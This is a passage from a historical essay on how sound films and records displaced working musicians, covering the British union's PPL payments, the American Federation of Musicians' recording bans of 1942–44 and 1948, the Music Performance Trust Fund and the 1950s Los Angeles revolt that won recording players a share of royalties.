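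*When Squawkies Became Talkies*, a study drawn largely from the union's records, describes how the union tried to resist sound films and then to soften their effects. The cinema owners' association was eager to drop orchestras, and the dismissals cut the union's income just as members needed help. The union had to dismiss some of its own organisers. Its membership fell by about two-thirds, from 20,000 in 1925 to under 7,000 in 1934 (Williamson 2014, *Cooperation and Conflict*). The AFM's membership fell by less than a third between 1929 and 1934. Some of the British players could claim unemployment insurance, which the United States did not yet have. Others looked for pupils, though fewer people now saw any point in training as a musician.

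Official unemployment figures cannot show how many musicians lost their jobs to sound. Britain's Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, told Parliament that 4,478 men and women were registered at employment exchanges on 22 June 1931 as wholly unemployed and seeking work as musicians (Hansard, 1931). She had no information on how far the talkies were responsible, and doubted that she could find an earlier figure for comparison. The count also omits anyone who had a little playing work, had registered for a different trade or had not registered.

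### The Carwardine case and Phonographic Performance Ltd

British musicians eventually received money from recordings through a right that belonged to the record companies. In February 1933 Stephen Carwardine played a record of an overture by Auber to customers in his Bristol restaurant. The Gramophone Company, which had issued the record, sued him. The judge ruled that the Copyright Act of 1911 gave record companies the sole right to play their records in public, as well as the right to prevent copying. The American Act of 1909 contained no equivalent because it gave no copyright in records.

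The company had not always wanted such a right. Williamson quotes its evidence to a government committee in 1909, when it called public performances "a great advertisement" and agreed that anyone who bought a disc should be free to play it in public. By 1933 the Depression had ruined record sales, and the companies could see how well composers were doing. The Performing Right Society, which collected fees for composers and publishers by licensing music in public places, took in £346,000 in 1935. It used test cases to establish how far its rights extended. *Radio Music in Public*, a newspaper report from London, describes a ruling that hotels and pubs needed the society's permission to play broadcasts to their guests through a loudspeaker. *Genealogies of copyright tariffs* (Bellido and Macmillan, 2026) calls this a "friendly action", which the society brought against a cooperative brewery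 to settle the law.

The two leading record companies, EMI (formed by a merger that included the Gramophone Company) and Decca, set up Phonographic Performance Ltd (PPL) in May 1934 to sell licences to people who played records in public. PPL's *Phonographic Performance Limited is founded* gives the date and describes Carwardine's business as a coffee shop.

The players had no legal claim to a share. A 1925 Act had made it an offence to record performers without their written consent, but the penalty was a fine. When a performers' association sued a film company under the Act, the court held that musicians had no property right that would let them stop the use of a recording. PPL nevertheless needed the goodwill of the people who made its records, so it volunteered 20 per cent of its net revenue to the musicians who had played on them. It decided to pay them directly rather than through the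 union. Cinema players who had never recorded received nothing from this offer.

The union did much better after the war. At its 1945 conference it resolved to limit the public use of records, obtain payment for that use and gain some control over PPL's licences. The record companies feared a strike like the American one, and in 1946 PPL agreed to pay the union 10 per cent of its net distributable revenue for two years and 12.5 per cent after that. A further 20 per cent went to featured performers, the artists whose names appeared on the records. Cloonan (2022), in *Musicians of the World Unite!*, reports that in 1948 a British delegate explained the deal to foreign unions by saying that the record industry could do nothing without the musicians' cooperation. Copyright law produced PPL's income, but the union, like the AFM, secured payment because it could withhold labour.

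The union also won limits on the use of records. From 1947 the BBC accepted "needletime", a cap on the recorded music it could broadcast, initially 28 hours a week across all its radio networks. The cap lasted until 1988. PPL made many venues employ musicians as a condition of their licences. Commercial radio stations, which began in the 1970s, had to spend 3 per cent of their advertising revenue on live music. The AFM had obtained a similar spending rule from American stations in 1938 but lost it within two years.

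### How the British union spent the money

The union's share was nominally for the unnamed musicians who had played on the records, but its executive decided to use the money "for the benefit of all musicians", reasoning that the minority who recorded were harming the majority who played live. Of these legal arrangements, this came closest to paying the people whom recordings displaced.

The money came very late for the cinema players. PPL made its first payment, of around £15,000, in 1951. Divided among the 4,478 musicians who were unemployed in June 1931, that would have been about £3 7s each, but the union did not distribute it to individuals. The money gathered interest for some years while officials settled its tax position, and PPL forbade its use in industrial disputes. Early grants went to the union's benevolent fund, a series of May Day dances, the Royal Philharmonic Orchestra and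 the Bournemouth Military Band. In 1959 the union's executive decided to spend much of the fund on creating live work, and from the mid-1960s a full-time official ran a campaign called Keep Music Live. Grants and loans helped the London Symphony Orchestra and Ronnie Scott's jazz club survive when they were close to closing.

These payments saved jobs for musicians who were still working, but a pianist who had left the trade in 1930 gained nothing from a loan to an orchestra. The featured performers and the record companies also received far more than the union did. In 1987 the union received £1.3 million. If its share was still 12.5 per cent, PPL had about £10.4 million to distribute, and £2.1 million would have gone to featured performers and about £7 million to the companies.

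### From the International Labour Organization to the Rome Convention

Musicians' unions elsewhere in Europe had wanted a common fund from the start. Egloff (2017), in *Copyright Stories*, describes two rival ideas of a performer's right in the 1920s. The first would have made performers co-authors of the music they played. Composers' societies opposed this because it would reduce their own share, and an international conference in Rome rejected it in 1928. Many orchestral players disliked it too, since only soloists and conductors could claim to have made a personal interpretation. Their unions instead proposed that anyone who broadcast a record or played it in public should pay a lump sum to finance free concerts and employ out-of-work musicians. They took the plan to the International Labour Organization (ILO), an agency founded alongside the League of Nations, which agreed to help.

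The record companies also organised, founding their international federation, the IFPI, in Rome in 1933 with the support of Mussolini's government. According to the federation's own history (IFPI 2013), one of its first aims was to extend the Carwardine ruling to other countries. Amedeo Giannini, the Italian official who led the founding congress, argued that the company was the true artist because it chose the works, the room and the position of the microphones, and that the players' work did not deserve copyright. RCA's lawyers tried a milder version of this argument in New York and lost. In 1939 the ILO drafted one treaty and an Italian-led commission drafted another that favoured the companies, but the war stopped work on both.

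When the unions founded an international federation in 1948, they were still debating whether the right was individual, so that a musician could sell it, or social, so that unions could use it to protect musicians in general. *On the history of International and Cuban neighbouring rights* (Aguilar, 2017) traces the eventual treaty to this conflict between the unions' collective plan and the companies' aims. The Rome Convention of 1961 provided for "equitable remuneration" when someone broadcasts a commercial record or plays it in public. Each country could direct the money to the performers, the record companies or both, or could opt out. The convention did not require the unions' fund for unemployed players. Film musicians gained even less, because Article 19 removes performers' power to object once they have agreed to appear in a film or on its soundtrack.

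Britain signed the Convention but gave performers no legal right to this payment for another 35 years. In the meantime, its collective arrangement ended. Commercial radio stations had lobbied against needletime and PPL's charges, and in 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a government competition body, recommended that PPL pay every performer on a recording directly. Hansard (1989) records that PPL was willing. The Commission did not criticise how the union had spent the money.

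After a long dispute, the union had to share out the payments for 1989 to 1994 among the individuals who had earned them. It distributed nearly £12 million between 1994 and 1996. Many of the sessions had few surviving records of who had played, and several musicians sometimes claimed the same part on a hit from the 1960s. Williamson concludes that the union relied partly on guesswork. In 2000 its general secretary lost an election to a rival who accused the union of living on money meant to compensate musicians for lost work.

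Performers gained the legal right in 1996, and the record companies agreed to give them half of PPL's revenue from broadcasting and public performance. Aguilar (2019), in *The collective management of performers' rights in the UK*, found that featured artists receive the largest part of that half and session players much less. European Union law has since dealt with the weakness that Whiteman's 1924 contract exposed. Performers there generally cannot sign away their right to be paid when others play their recordings to the public, as Wolters Kluwer's *A bittersweet symphony for the Belgian National Orchestra* explains. But these payments go only to people who played on the recording.

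## The recording ban of 1942–44 and the first royalty fund

After the Whiteman ruling, American musicians could still refuse to make records. In 1942 Petrillo began a recording ban to make record companies pay the union a small sum on each disc. The union spent the money on free concerts, mostly hiring musicians who had not played on the records.

### The 1929 proposal and the Chicago ban

In the spring of 1929, the New York committee that wanted to share out the surviving theatre jobs also proposed two charges on recordings to finance a relief fund for musicians. According to Allegro, the local's magazine, the committee wanted to add 25 per cent to the price of recorded music in every form and to collect a royalty on talking pictures.

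The film industry could have afforded the royalty. Cinemas sold about 90 million tickets a week in 1930, so just over half a cent a ticket would have covered the annual wage loss of $26 million. But the union had no way to collect it. Theatres with sound equipment could ignore a strike, and Weber opposed any refusal to record.

In 1935, when a radio station broadcast a band from a hotel, the New York local asked the hotel for an extra $3 per musician for the union's unemployment relief fund. Heinl Radio Business Letter (1935) reported the hotel owners' reply: "I cannot see why the union expects us to support the unemployed musicians". The hotels eventually paid, but record companies and broadcasters later raised the same objection.

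Petrillo had meanwhile tested the tactic of refusing to record. His Chicago ban began on 1 February 1937 and lasted 18 months, although he knew the work might move to other cities. Leiter puts the cost to Chicago's musicians at $250,000 in wages, enough to employ 64 players at $50 a week for the same period. The ban pushed Weber into the talks that won $2 million a year for radio staff musicians, but the Chicago players lost wages for a gain that musicians elsewhere shared.

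Under a national ban, record companies could not move their sessions to another American city, provided the union controlled the players. From late 1938 the AFM licensed record companies to hire only union members, and members could work only for licensed firms. After 1940 Petrillo also brought in the solo instrumentalists, who had belonged to another union, and the Boston Symphony, which had held out against the AFM for years. In 1929 Weber had feared that employers would pay the best players to leave the union. By 1942 a player who left would lose the right to work in unionised theatres, hotels and clubs, where most professionals earned most of their living.

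### A strike without a demand

On 25 June 1942 Petrillo told the companies that his members would stop recording on 1 August. The order covered both ordinary records and transcriptions, which were discs made for radio stations. The United States had been at war for six months, and Elmer Davis, who ran the government's Office of War Information, reminded Petrillo that he had recently dedicated the union to "Music For Morale" and asked him to withdraw the order. Petrillo refused, but he let musicians go on recording for the armed forces.

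His letter did not say what would end the ban. When senators asked him in January 1943 what he wanted, he eventually answered, "We want more work." The exchange appears in the National Association of Broadcasters' *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943), a selection of testimony issued by his main opponents. The union's own journal, *International Musician* (1942), had argued that the companies should help find a solution but had paid for a publicity campaign instead. Until then the union had announced its terms for recording work and the companies had accepted them, so neither side had much practice negotiating.

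Petrillo repeated to the senators his 1929 argument that musicians were making the machine that replaced them. One senator objected that hit records by the bandleader Paul Whiteman created work for other bands that played the same tunes. Petrillo accepted this only in part. He said the union had no interest in making Whiteman richer and wanted to use him "as a club" to get jobs for its unemployed members. He was asking successful recording musicians to give up income to help others, as he had wanted the Hollywood studio players to do in 1929.

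The National Association of Broadcasters replied that Petrillo was asking its industry to support people it had never employed or replaced. Petrillo could not say how many of his 138,000 members earned their living mainly from other jobs, and he gave no concrete example of a musician who had lost work to radio. Nearly a fifth of the members were in the armed forces, and the country was short of workers. The association pointed out that union membership had grown by 20,000 in a decade, but this shows little, since joining the union did not guarantee a job. Its complaint about the strike's target was stronger, because film studios had made the soundtracks that replaced the theatre players, while Petrillo was striking against record companies to put pressure on radio stations.

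In February 1943 the union finally proposed that the companies pay a fee on each record and transcription into a fund for reducing unemployment among musicians. The companies refused, for much the same reason as the hotel owners had in 1935.

### Stockpiles, singers and shellac

The record companies had recorded as much as they could in the weeks before the ban. They released these recordings gradually and searched their back catalogues for old ones that might sell again, according to the University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*.

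The record companies also tried several ways of making new records. The AFM did not represent singers, so some companies recorded them with vocal groups that imitated an orchestra. Petrillo warned the leading singers that the union would remember what they did during the ban, and they agreed to stop. The companies also recorded harmonicas and ocarinas, which the union did not cover, but few people bought these records. Some musicians recorded secretly under pseudonyms such as Peter Piper. A few discs came from Mexico and Cuba, but the British musicians' union promised to block exports from Britain. When the New York disc jockey Martin Block played American tunes on records that a friend had sent him from England, the AFM struck his station until he agreed to stop.

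At first the ban hurt the companies less than it would have in peacetime, because they were short of shellac, a resin that came only from India and normally made up a fifth of the material in a record. The government limited how much shellac each company could use, so they could not have pressed many more discs even with new music. A history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which succeeded the union's fund, describes the industry as in free fall by the summer of 1943. But Leiter considers the ban "not too burdensome" and attributes the fall in output to the shellac shortage. The Trust Fund also claims that the ban created more live work on radio, but it gives no figures.

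### The government's attempts to end the ban

The Justice Department sued the union under antitrust law. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 1942 because it arose from a labour dispute, and an Act of Congress barred courts from issuing injunctions against strikes. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in February 1943. The dispute then went to the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes, and the union argued there that this was not a labour dispute.

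The Board took the case in July 1943. A panel recommended in March 1944 that the musicians return to work and that the companies pay no royalty. In June the full Board ordered the musicians back at once, but it also told both sides to negotiate how much the companies should pay into a fund, which was the union's main demand. The union still refused to work for the remaining companies unless they signed the same contract as the others.

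On 4 October 1944 President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply, writing that "what you regard as your loss will be your country's gain". Petrillo had said in 1942 that he would end the ban if the President asked, but he now refused, saying that most companies had signed and that he could not offer better terms to the holdouts. Roosevelt had told him that the dispute was not harming the war effort enough to justify seizing the industry, so refusing carried little risk.

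### Why Decca settled first

Decca had signed in September 1943, more than a year before Columbia and RCA Victor. During a strike, a company with a large back catalogue can keep selling old recordings and loses only its new releases, whereas a company that depends on current hits loses most of its business. Mars (2016), the New York local's lawyer, explains in *The Silence Was Deafening*, a history of the bans, that Decca was too small to stockpile many recordings and could not have survived a long strike without new ones. Capitol, another small company, also settled early.

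Columbia and Victor could wait longer, and they had more to lose by giving in. They belonged to the CBS and NBC radio networks, which feared that a royalty on records would lead to one on broadcasts.

Decca's settlement made waiting more expensive for the companies that had not settled. As long as no company could record, none could take the others' customers with new songs. After September 1943, Decca recorded almost all the new tunes. Phil Schaap Jazz's *Coleman Hawkins 1943-44 Recordings* reports that small firms, many of them new, also accepted the union's terms and filled the gap. In 1944 the government allowed the industry much more shellac, so these companies could press more of what they had recorded. The violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive contract with Victor and signed with Decca, and other stars might have followed.

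In November 1944 Columbia and Victor gave in after more than 27 months. Motion Picture Herald (1944) quoted an RCA Victor manager as saying that the company had to pay or "abandon our record business". The contracts also let the two companies' artists record for competitors if the union struck against either company again.

### What the companies paid

About 600 companies eventually signed contracts of this kind. They paid a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record, rising to five cents on a two-dollar record, and 2.5 per cent of the price of more expensive records. Owners who rented transcriptions to stations for repeated use paid 3 per cent of their income from them. Transcriptions for a single broadcast were exempt.

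On a 35-cent record, the fee was 0.7 per cent of the price. The New York committee's 25 per cent surcharge would have added nearly nine cents, or 35 times as much. Even on a two-dollar record, the companies paid a tenth of what the committee had wanted.

The fee also took little from the businesses that used records in place of musicians. About 80 per cent of records went to homes, 19 per cent to jukeboxes and 1 per cent to radio stations. The record company paid the union once for a disc, and a station could then play it hundreds of times. Leiter notes that record prices did not rise, so the stations paid nothing extra. The union had also given up trying to stop stations from using records. The film studios were not part of the agreement.

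In late 1944 Petrillo predicted that the fund would receive $4 million a year, according to Motion Picture Herald. It received slightly more than $4.5 million in a little over four years, or about $1.1 million a year. The annual amount rose as the companies sold more records, especially expensive ones.

### Who received the money

The union alone controlled the fund. The contracts required it to promote musical culture by employing live musicians, and limited administrative costs to 5 per cent. The union let the money build up until February 1947, when it adopted a plan drawn up by Petrillo and the presidents of three locals. By then, a theatre musician dismissed in October 1930 had waited more than 16 years.

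Each local received a budget of $10.43 per member in the first round and hired its own members to play free performances, which the national union had to approve. Over three years the fund paid for nearly 19,000 performances at veterans' hospitals, schools and other institutions. Dances for teenagers were the most common and symphony concerts the least common. Leiter counts more than 450,000 single engagements at roughly $10 each, or about 24 players per performance. Mars counts 45,000 musicians. If both are right, the average musician played about ten times and earned about $100 over the three years.

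These payments were small beside the theatre musicians' losses. Consumer prices in 1947–49 averaged about 37 per cent more than in 1929, so the annual wage loss of $26 million was equivalent to about $36 million. If the fund spent its $4.5 million evenly over three years, it paid out $1.5 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the adjusted loss. Heinl Radio-Television News Service's *Sam Rosenbaum Takes Over Free Music Project for Petrillo* (1949) reported that the union had distributed nearly all of the money by April 1949, which implies spending of about $2 million a year, or 6 per cent.

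Both percentages compare the whole fund with the theatre losses, although former theatre players received only part of the money. If all 9,885 musicians who had lost jobs by 1931 had still been union members, and each had earned an equal share of the first allocation, they would have received $103,000 in total. That is $10.43 each, or about a fifth of their old weekly wage.

The formula also favoured small towns. The three largest locals received the full $10.43 for each of their first 5,000 members and only $2 for each additional member. A local of 17,000, the size of New York's in 1930, would have received about $4.50 per member. Yet New York had lost 1,700 theatre jobs by 1931, and many small-town cinema musicians had never belonged to the union.

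Members of some locals complained that officials hired their favourites, who were not necessarily unemployed. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session musician Jay Berliner recalls a widespread belief in the big-city locals that Petrillo used the fund to buy votes at union conventions. The formula gave members some reason for suspicion, because no local could send more than three delegates and the many small locals could outvote the few large ones. But Berliner offers no proof, and Leiter thought the union's leaders were sincere.

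### The Taft-Hartley Act and the second ban

The fund worried employers outside music as well. In Hollywood, other unions revived requests for similar fees. The coal miners' union then won a welfare fund, and critics feared that every union would want one. The AFM argued that its case was different because a record could replace a musician again and again, while coal could be burned only once, so miners did not put themselves out of work by digging it.

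In 1947 Congress restricted such funds in the Taft-Hartley Act. An employer could now pay into a union welfare fund only on three conditions:

1. The agreement had to set out the fund's purpose in writing.
2. Employers and the union had to control the spending equally, with a neutral umpire to settle disagreements.
3. The money had to go solely to employees of the contributing companies and their families.

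The AFM's fund failed the second condition because the union ran it alone. It also appeared to fail the third, since most of the musicians it hired had never worked for a record company. Petrillo could have accepted shared control and paid only the recording musicians, but he thought the fund would then lose its main value, which was helping the people whom records had replaced.

The contracts expired on 31 December 1947, and the union stopped recording again the next day. Petrillo announced that it would never again work for any record company, but few people believed him. He also threatened to have the union make its own records. Antitrust law probably ruled this out, because the union would have been the only producer of instrumental music.

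The large companies had prepared even better this time, stockpiling so many recordings that an immediate end to the ban would have lost them money. They lacked only newly written songs. Small companies were again less ready. As the ban went on, more records came in from abroad and more musicians recorded secretly. The transcription companies also brought charges under the new Act, claiming the ban was an illegal boycott, but an official rejected the charges in December 1948.

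Petrillo had begun negotiating in September, and the two sides signed on 14 December. Their agreement created the Music Performance Trust Fund to provide free public music. Because the public was the official beneficiary, the rule about the companies' own employees apparently no longer applied. The companies appointed the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, and the Secretary of Labor would choose his successors. The trustee could hire non-union musicians. The Attorney General and the Labor Department's chief lawyer accepted the plan because the trustee would not represent the union.

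The new payments ranged from 1 per cent of the price of records under a dollar to 2.5 per cent for those over two dollars. A 35-cent record now brought in about a third of a cent instead of a quarter of a cent. Wages for recording sessions did not change. After almost a year without recording, the union kept the royalty and slightly increased it on cheap records, but lost control of the money.

### What the bans cost

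Recording musicians lost work so that the fund could be set up. Berliner calls Petrillo their enemy and puts their lost wages in the first ban in the millions. He gives no calculation, but the estimate is plausible, since Chicago's musicians alone had lost $250,000 in 18 months. Some of this work may have been moved earlier rather than lost, because companies held extra sessions before each ban. Together the two bans lasted about a third of the decade, and the musicians who stopped work received no royalty when either one ended.

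Leiter reports that members of well-known bands and orchestras made very few complaints at the time, though musicians who needed union permission to work had good reason not to complain. Those who recorded did benefit from a 37.5 per cent pay rise in October 1946, which brought the standard fee for a three-hour session to $41.25. The ban was hardest to justify for symphony orchestras. Many relied on recording income, and the union admitted that their records did not replace live players, but it refused to exempt them.

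The ban was also unpopular. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 1942, 73 per cent of people wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo and 12 per cent did not. Newspapers called him "Little Caesar" and the "Musical Hitler". In 1943, at Roosevelt's suggestion, the union paid leading orchestras more than $100,000 to give free concerts in small towns. Audiences liked them, but some union members thought the money should have gone to unemployed musicians. Leiter believed that the anger over the ban would have faded if Petrillo had not also kept schoolchildren off the radio. If so, the ban was only partly responsible for the laws that later restricted the union.

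Mars also argues that the ban helped end the era of the big bands, because bands could not record at the height of their popularity while singers could. worldhistory.us cites Frank Sinatra, who left Tommy Dorsey's band in 1942 and recorded with vocal groups during the ban. The ban probably helped some singers, but that does not show that it caused the bands' decline. Bands could still play on the radio and record for the troops, and the war was taking many of their players. The shellac shortage would have limited their record sales even without the ban.

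Decca settled earlier, so its bands could record again after about 14 months, while those at Columbia and Victor had to wait 27. If the ban was a major cause, Decca's bands should have kept their popularity longer, but Mars does not compare the two groups.

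## The Music Performance Trust Fund and the dispute over who should be paid

In 1948, the union and the record companies created the Music Performance Trust Fund to end the second recording ban. The fund collected a royalty on records and spent it on free concerts. Most of the musicians it paid had not played on the records. In 1956 the recording musicians of Los Angeles rebelled against this arrangement, and by 1961 they had won half of the money.

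### From record sales to concerts

The fund's royalty was a percentage of each record's price. A 35-cent single brought in about a third of a cent, while a $4 album, at the top rate of 2.5 per cent, brought in ten cents. Long-playing albums went on sale in 1948, the year of the agreement, and their higher prices probably explain much of the fund's early growth.

The trustee had to spend the money on free performances by instrumental musicians, and the union's locals helped to arrange them. The Music Performance Trust Fund's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the current process. A local finds a sponsor, such as a library, a school or a care home, and the sponsor employs the musicians. The trustee approves the plan, and after the performance the fund pays the sponsor an agreed share of the cost. The Secretary of Labor used to choose the trustee, but an oversight committee now does.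 It most recently chose Greg Linn, whom the fund introduced as an industry veteran.

The fund started small. Its first-year income was $270,000, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. By 1955 it was spending more than $2 million a year. That figure comes from a Reader's Digest article quoted by Burlingame (1997), in *For the Record*, a history of the Los Angeles revolt. Local 655 also gives figures for 2004, which can be set beside the fund's latest report:

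| Year | Paid for musicians | Performances | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | $2.08 million | Unknown | $11.60 per "beneficiary" |
| 2004 | $10 million | 11,000 | $909 per performance |
| 2024–25 | $4.7 million | 4,728 | $997 per performance |

The latest total is slightly too high because it adds Canadian and US dollars together without converting them. In 2024–25 the average symphony concert received about $4,470, and the average performance at a senior citizens' centre received about $440. The fund does not publish the number of musicians it pays, but if a quartet had split the overall average payment, each member would have received about $250.

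The 1955 average of $11.60 was less than a union musician earned from one hour of recording. Reader's Digest called the payments an unemployment benefit and said that 179,000 people had received them. That would have been more than two-thirds of the union's members, so the figure may have been a count of engagements instead of people. The union's earlier fund had paid for about 150,000 engagements a year at roughly $10 each, close to the 1955 figures, and had spread them among about 45,000 musicians. If the same number shared the 1955 money, the average was about $46 for the year, a little more than the $41.25 fee for one three-hour recording session.

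### Who received the money

Critics complained that most recipients did not depend on music. Burlingame describes them as mainly dentists, merchants and machinists who played an instrument now and then. Jay Berliner, the session musician who called Petrillo an enemy of recording players, wrote in Allegro that the great majority earned their living in other professions. The saxophonist Justin Gordon, one of the Los Angeles rebels, told Burlingame that locals too small to put on a concert shared out the cash. That would have broken the fund's rules, and Gordon gave no example.

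None of these critics was neutral. The Recording Musicians Association, which campaigns for session players within the union, published Burlingame's book, and Berliner had been an officer of the association for ten years. But they were probably right about the part-timers. The union's first standing resolution, quoted in the American Federation of Musicians' *125 Years*, defined a professional musician as anyone who was paid to play. In 1931, two-fifths of the Washington local's members already had another main occupation.

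A musician with another job could still have lost work to recordings. One of the musicians dismissed in Washington was trying to become a machinist again in 1931. If he succeeded and still played at weekends in the 1950s, he would have seemed undeserving to the critics. The fund did not ask why its musicians had other jobs, so nobody can say how many had taken them after losing work to recordings.

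The fund's defenders valued it for supporting live music and bringing paid work to places that had little. The American Federation of Musicians says that the earlier fund became the world's largest single employer of live musicians when payments began in 1947. This may be true of the number of people hired, but each of them worked very little. The $2.08 million spent in 1955 would have supported only about 510 full-time musicians at a 1929 theatre wage adjusted for inflation.

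The claim about small towns is easier to support. In 2024–25 New York, Los Angeles and Nashville, the main centres of American recording, together received less than a fifth of the money. Thunder Bay, a small city in northern Ontario, had 207 performances, more than New York or Los Angeles, although each cost the fund only about 127 Canadian dollars. Few people in such places could make a full-time living from playing, so a rule against part-timers would have excluded most local musicians.

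The fund did almost nothing for the musicians who had lost theatre jobs by 1931. Consumer prices were about 57 per cent higher in 1955 than in 1929, so the annual wage loss of $26 million was equivalent to about $41 million. The fund's entire spending that year was about 5 per cent of this. If all 9,885 displaced musicians had still been playing and each had received between $11.60 and $46, their share would have been:

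9,885 × $11.60 = $115,000, or 0.3 per cent of the adjusted loss;
9,885 × $46 = $455,000, or 1.1 per cent.

Many of them were no longer playing. The Washington musician who was living on his savings at 56 would have been 80. Even if the trustee had found all the displaced musicians and divided the whole $2.08 million among them, each would have received about $210, less than three weeks of their old wage.

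### What the Los Angeles musicians lost

The musicians who made records and film soundtracks had accepted the original royalty with little open protest. Then Petrillo began to direct other payments into the fund, and some of these changes took away work or money the musicians were already receiving.

The first was a charge on television, under an agreement Petrillo negotiated with the four networks in 1951. A producer who wanted union musicians to record the score for a filmed programme had to pay the fund 5 per cent of the programme's whole budget, and another 5 per cent for each rerun. The trombonist Lloyd Ulyate gave Burlingame the example of a half-hour programme with a budget of $50,000, whose producer owed the fund $2,500 before hiring any musicians. At the rate for making records, that would have paid 60 musicians for a three-hour session.

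A few producers paid the charge, including the makers of *I Love Lucy* and *Dragnet*. Desi Arnaz, a star of *I Love Lucy*, flew to New York with five of his musicians in 1952 to discuss it, but Petrillo would not change it. Most other producers used music recorded in England, Germany or Mexico, which they could reuse in programme after programme without paying the fund or an American musician. By 1955 four-fifths of filmed television programmes had scores of this kind.

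Petrillo had meant to fund live music by charging for recorded music, but his charge applied only to producers who employed American musicians. Producers who used foreign recordings did those musicians the most harm and paid nothing. The royalty on records was much safer because it was a tiny share of the price, and a record company could not avoid it by buying a few hours of stock music.

The second grievance was about wages. In 1954 the record companies agreed to raise the $41.25 session fee by 10 per cent, the first increase in eight years, but the union had them pay the increase into the fund. By the late 1950s the diverted increases came to 21 per cent, consistent with two successive rises of 10 per cent, and each musician was losing $8.66 a session. According to the union's own history, its 1955 negotiations brought more money for the funds but no rise in pay, which angered full-time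 recording musicians.

In June 1955 Petrillo and the union's executive board took a third payment away from musicians. Those who had played on a cinema film had each been receiving $25 when the studio sold it to television, and the board told the studios to pay this into the fund instead. One estimate put the Los Angeles musicians' losses at $2.5 million in nine months, which implies 100,000 payments of $25.

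These three measures differed from the 1943 royalty, which musicians had never received themselves and could think of as the companies' money, even though the union might have bargained for higher wages instead. But a musician who had been getting $25 for each film could see exactly how much he had lost to the fund. The saxophonist Phil Sobel told Burlingame that he had confronted Petrillo and insisted that his own family come before the trust fund.

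### The revolt and the Musicians Guild

The Los Angeles local voted in September 1955 to appeal against the loss of the film payments and against the fund's policy in general. Its vice-president, Cecil Read, a first trumpet player in films and television, put the case to Petrillo and the executive board in New York the following January. According to Read, Petrillo shouted and pounded the table for about an hour and said, "I would kill before I would let anyone touch that fund," then added that he was not a killing man.

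The rebels had little chance of changing the policy by a vote. The Los Angeles local was the second largest in the union, but its 16,500 members were only about 6 per cent of the total. Many small locals gained from the fund and could outvote it at conventions. A clause in the union's constitution also let the president change its rules as he saw fit.

On 27 February 1956, about 2,800 members of the local met at the Hollywood Palladium, shouted down its president, whom they considered loyal to Petrillo, and replaced him with Read. Read told them that Petrillo was using the fund to keep himself in office. The national union tried Read and 12 of his supporters and expelled them. Delegates to that June's convention spent a day debating the expulsions, heard a secret recording of a meeting at which Read had discussed taking the union to court, and upheld the expulsions. Petrillo defended the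 fund at the convention as a new principle of "givin' money to the non-employed", and the delegates roared in approval.

Recording musicians were among the best-paid players in the country, partly because their recordings had replaced so many other musicians. Petrillo reasonably argued that they should share some of what they earned, but he weakened his case by calling them "selfish" and "$800-a-week Communist fiddle players". The expelled men answered that they could not share a payment they had not yet received, and that the people who voted to take the money also spent it.

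The rebels paid their lawyers by passing an envelope around at recording sessions. Each player put in a dollar, and Frank Sinatra put in a hundred. The trumpeter Uan Rasey estimated that they raised $260,000 in all. Over the next year they filed four lawsuits claiming more than $15 million in damages. The suits effectively stopped film producers, television distributors and record companies from paying reuse fees and royalties into the fund. The union eventually settled the suits for about $3.5 million, and the courts agreed that the diverted pay rises belonged to the musicians.

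In February 1958 the union called a strike after its talks with the major film studios broke down. About 300 musicians with permanent jobs in the studio orchestras walked out. Read and his allies had now lost their studio wages as well as the film payments and the television work that had gone to foreign recordings. In March they left the AFM and founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America.

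Many musicians who shared Read's aims refused to join. Max Herman, who had managed Read's campaign for vice-president of the local, thought the reformers could get what they wanted without a second union. Marl Young, a pianist and the first Black member of the local's board, opposed punishing the Guild's supporters but worried about dividing the musicians. "When you split," he said, "the employers can just murder you." Friends of thirty or forty years stopped speaking.

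Petrillo announced his retirement in May, after 18 years as president. In July the studio musicians voted 580 to 484 to have the Guild bargain for them, in an election supervised by the federal labour board. The recording musicians left the union because it had taken so much from them, not because studios hired the best players away, as Weber had once feared.

The Guild ended the strike after 20 weeks. Producers of filmed television series agreed to hold at least one recording session for every 13 episodes, and in return they no longer had to pay the 5 per cent charge. This minimum guaranteed very little work, but producers soon held many more sessions than it required. The AFM made a separate agreement with the television company Revue that guaranteed musicians $2 million in wages. Within two years, foreign recordings had almost disappeared from filmed television. The success of *Peter Gunn*,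 a detective series with a jazz score, also encouraged producers to commission new music, so the end of the charge was probably not the only cause.

Young's warning was partly right, however. The studios no longer had to keep permanent orchestras, so their players had to compete for work one film at a time. The AFM also accused the Guild of giving up payments for the reuse of films. The Guild's leaders regretted the loss of the orchestras but thought musicians would gain from the growth in television work.

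### The settlement of 1961

Petrillo's successor, Herman Kenin, had dealt with the Los Angeles rebels as the union's representative on the West Coast. He gave up the president's power to change the rules, dropped the 5 per cent charge, reduced payments to the trust fund and returned the 21 per cent increase to the musicians who made records. He also set up a pension plan for musicians who moved from one employer to another. Petrillo's union had offered them no pension, although Burlingame says it diverted $275,000 from the trust fund into a pension scheme for its senior officials.

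In September 1960 the studio musicians voted 473 to 408 to return to the AFM. The AFM's next contract with the studios required six recording sessions for every 13 one-hour episodes, up from one under the Guild's contract, and added pension contributions.

The Guild still had contracts with some record companies and television producers, but few New York musicians were willing to join it. After several months of private talks, Kenin set out the terms of a merger in a letter to Read dated 5 September 1961. The union would try to renegotiate its record contracts so that half the money owed to the trust fund went to the musicians who had made the records. Musicians could vote on their own contracts, and an advisory committee of recording players would take part in negotiations. The union also promised to seek reuse payments in other kinds of recording and to readmit the Guild's members without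 penalty. The Guild then dissolved.

Half of the money went to the recording musicians through the Special Payments Fund, set up in 1964, and the other half stayed in the concert fund. Ten years after losing a pay rise, the recording musicians were receiving a share of the royalty on top of their wages.

### How the Special Payments Fund shares its money

The Special Payments Fund does not pay musicians according to how well their own records sell. It puts the companies' payments into a single pool and divides them in proportion to each musician's union recording wages over the previous five years. Recent work counts for more. Wages from the latest year count in full, and those from the four years before it count at 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent. *Main Annual Distribution*, a page explaining the fund's rules, sets out the calculation:

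payment = money in the pool × (musician's weighted wages ÷ all musicians' weighted wages)

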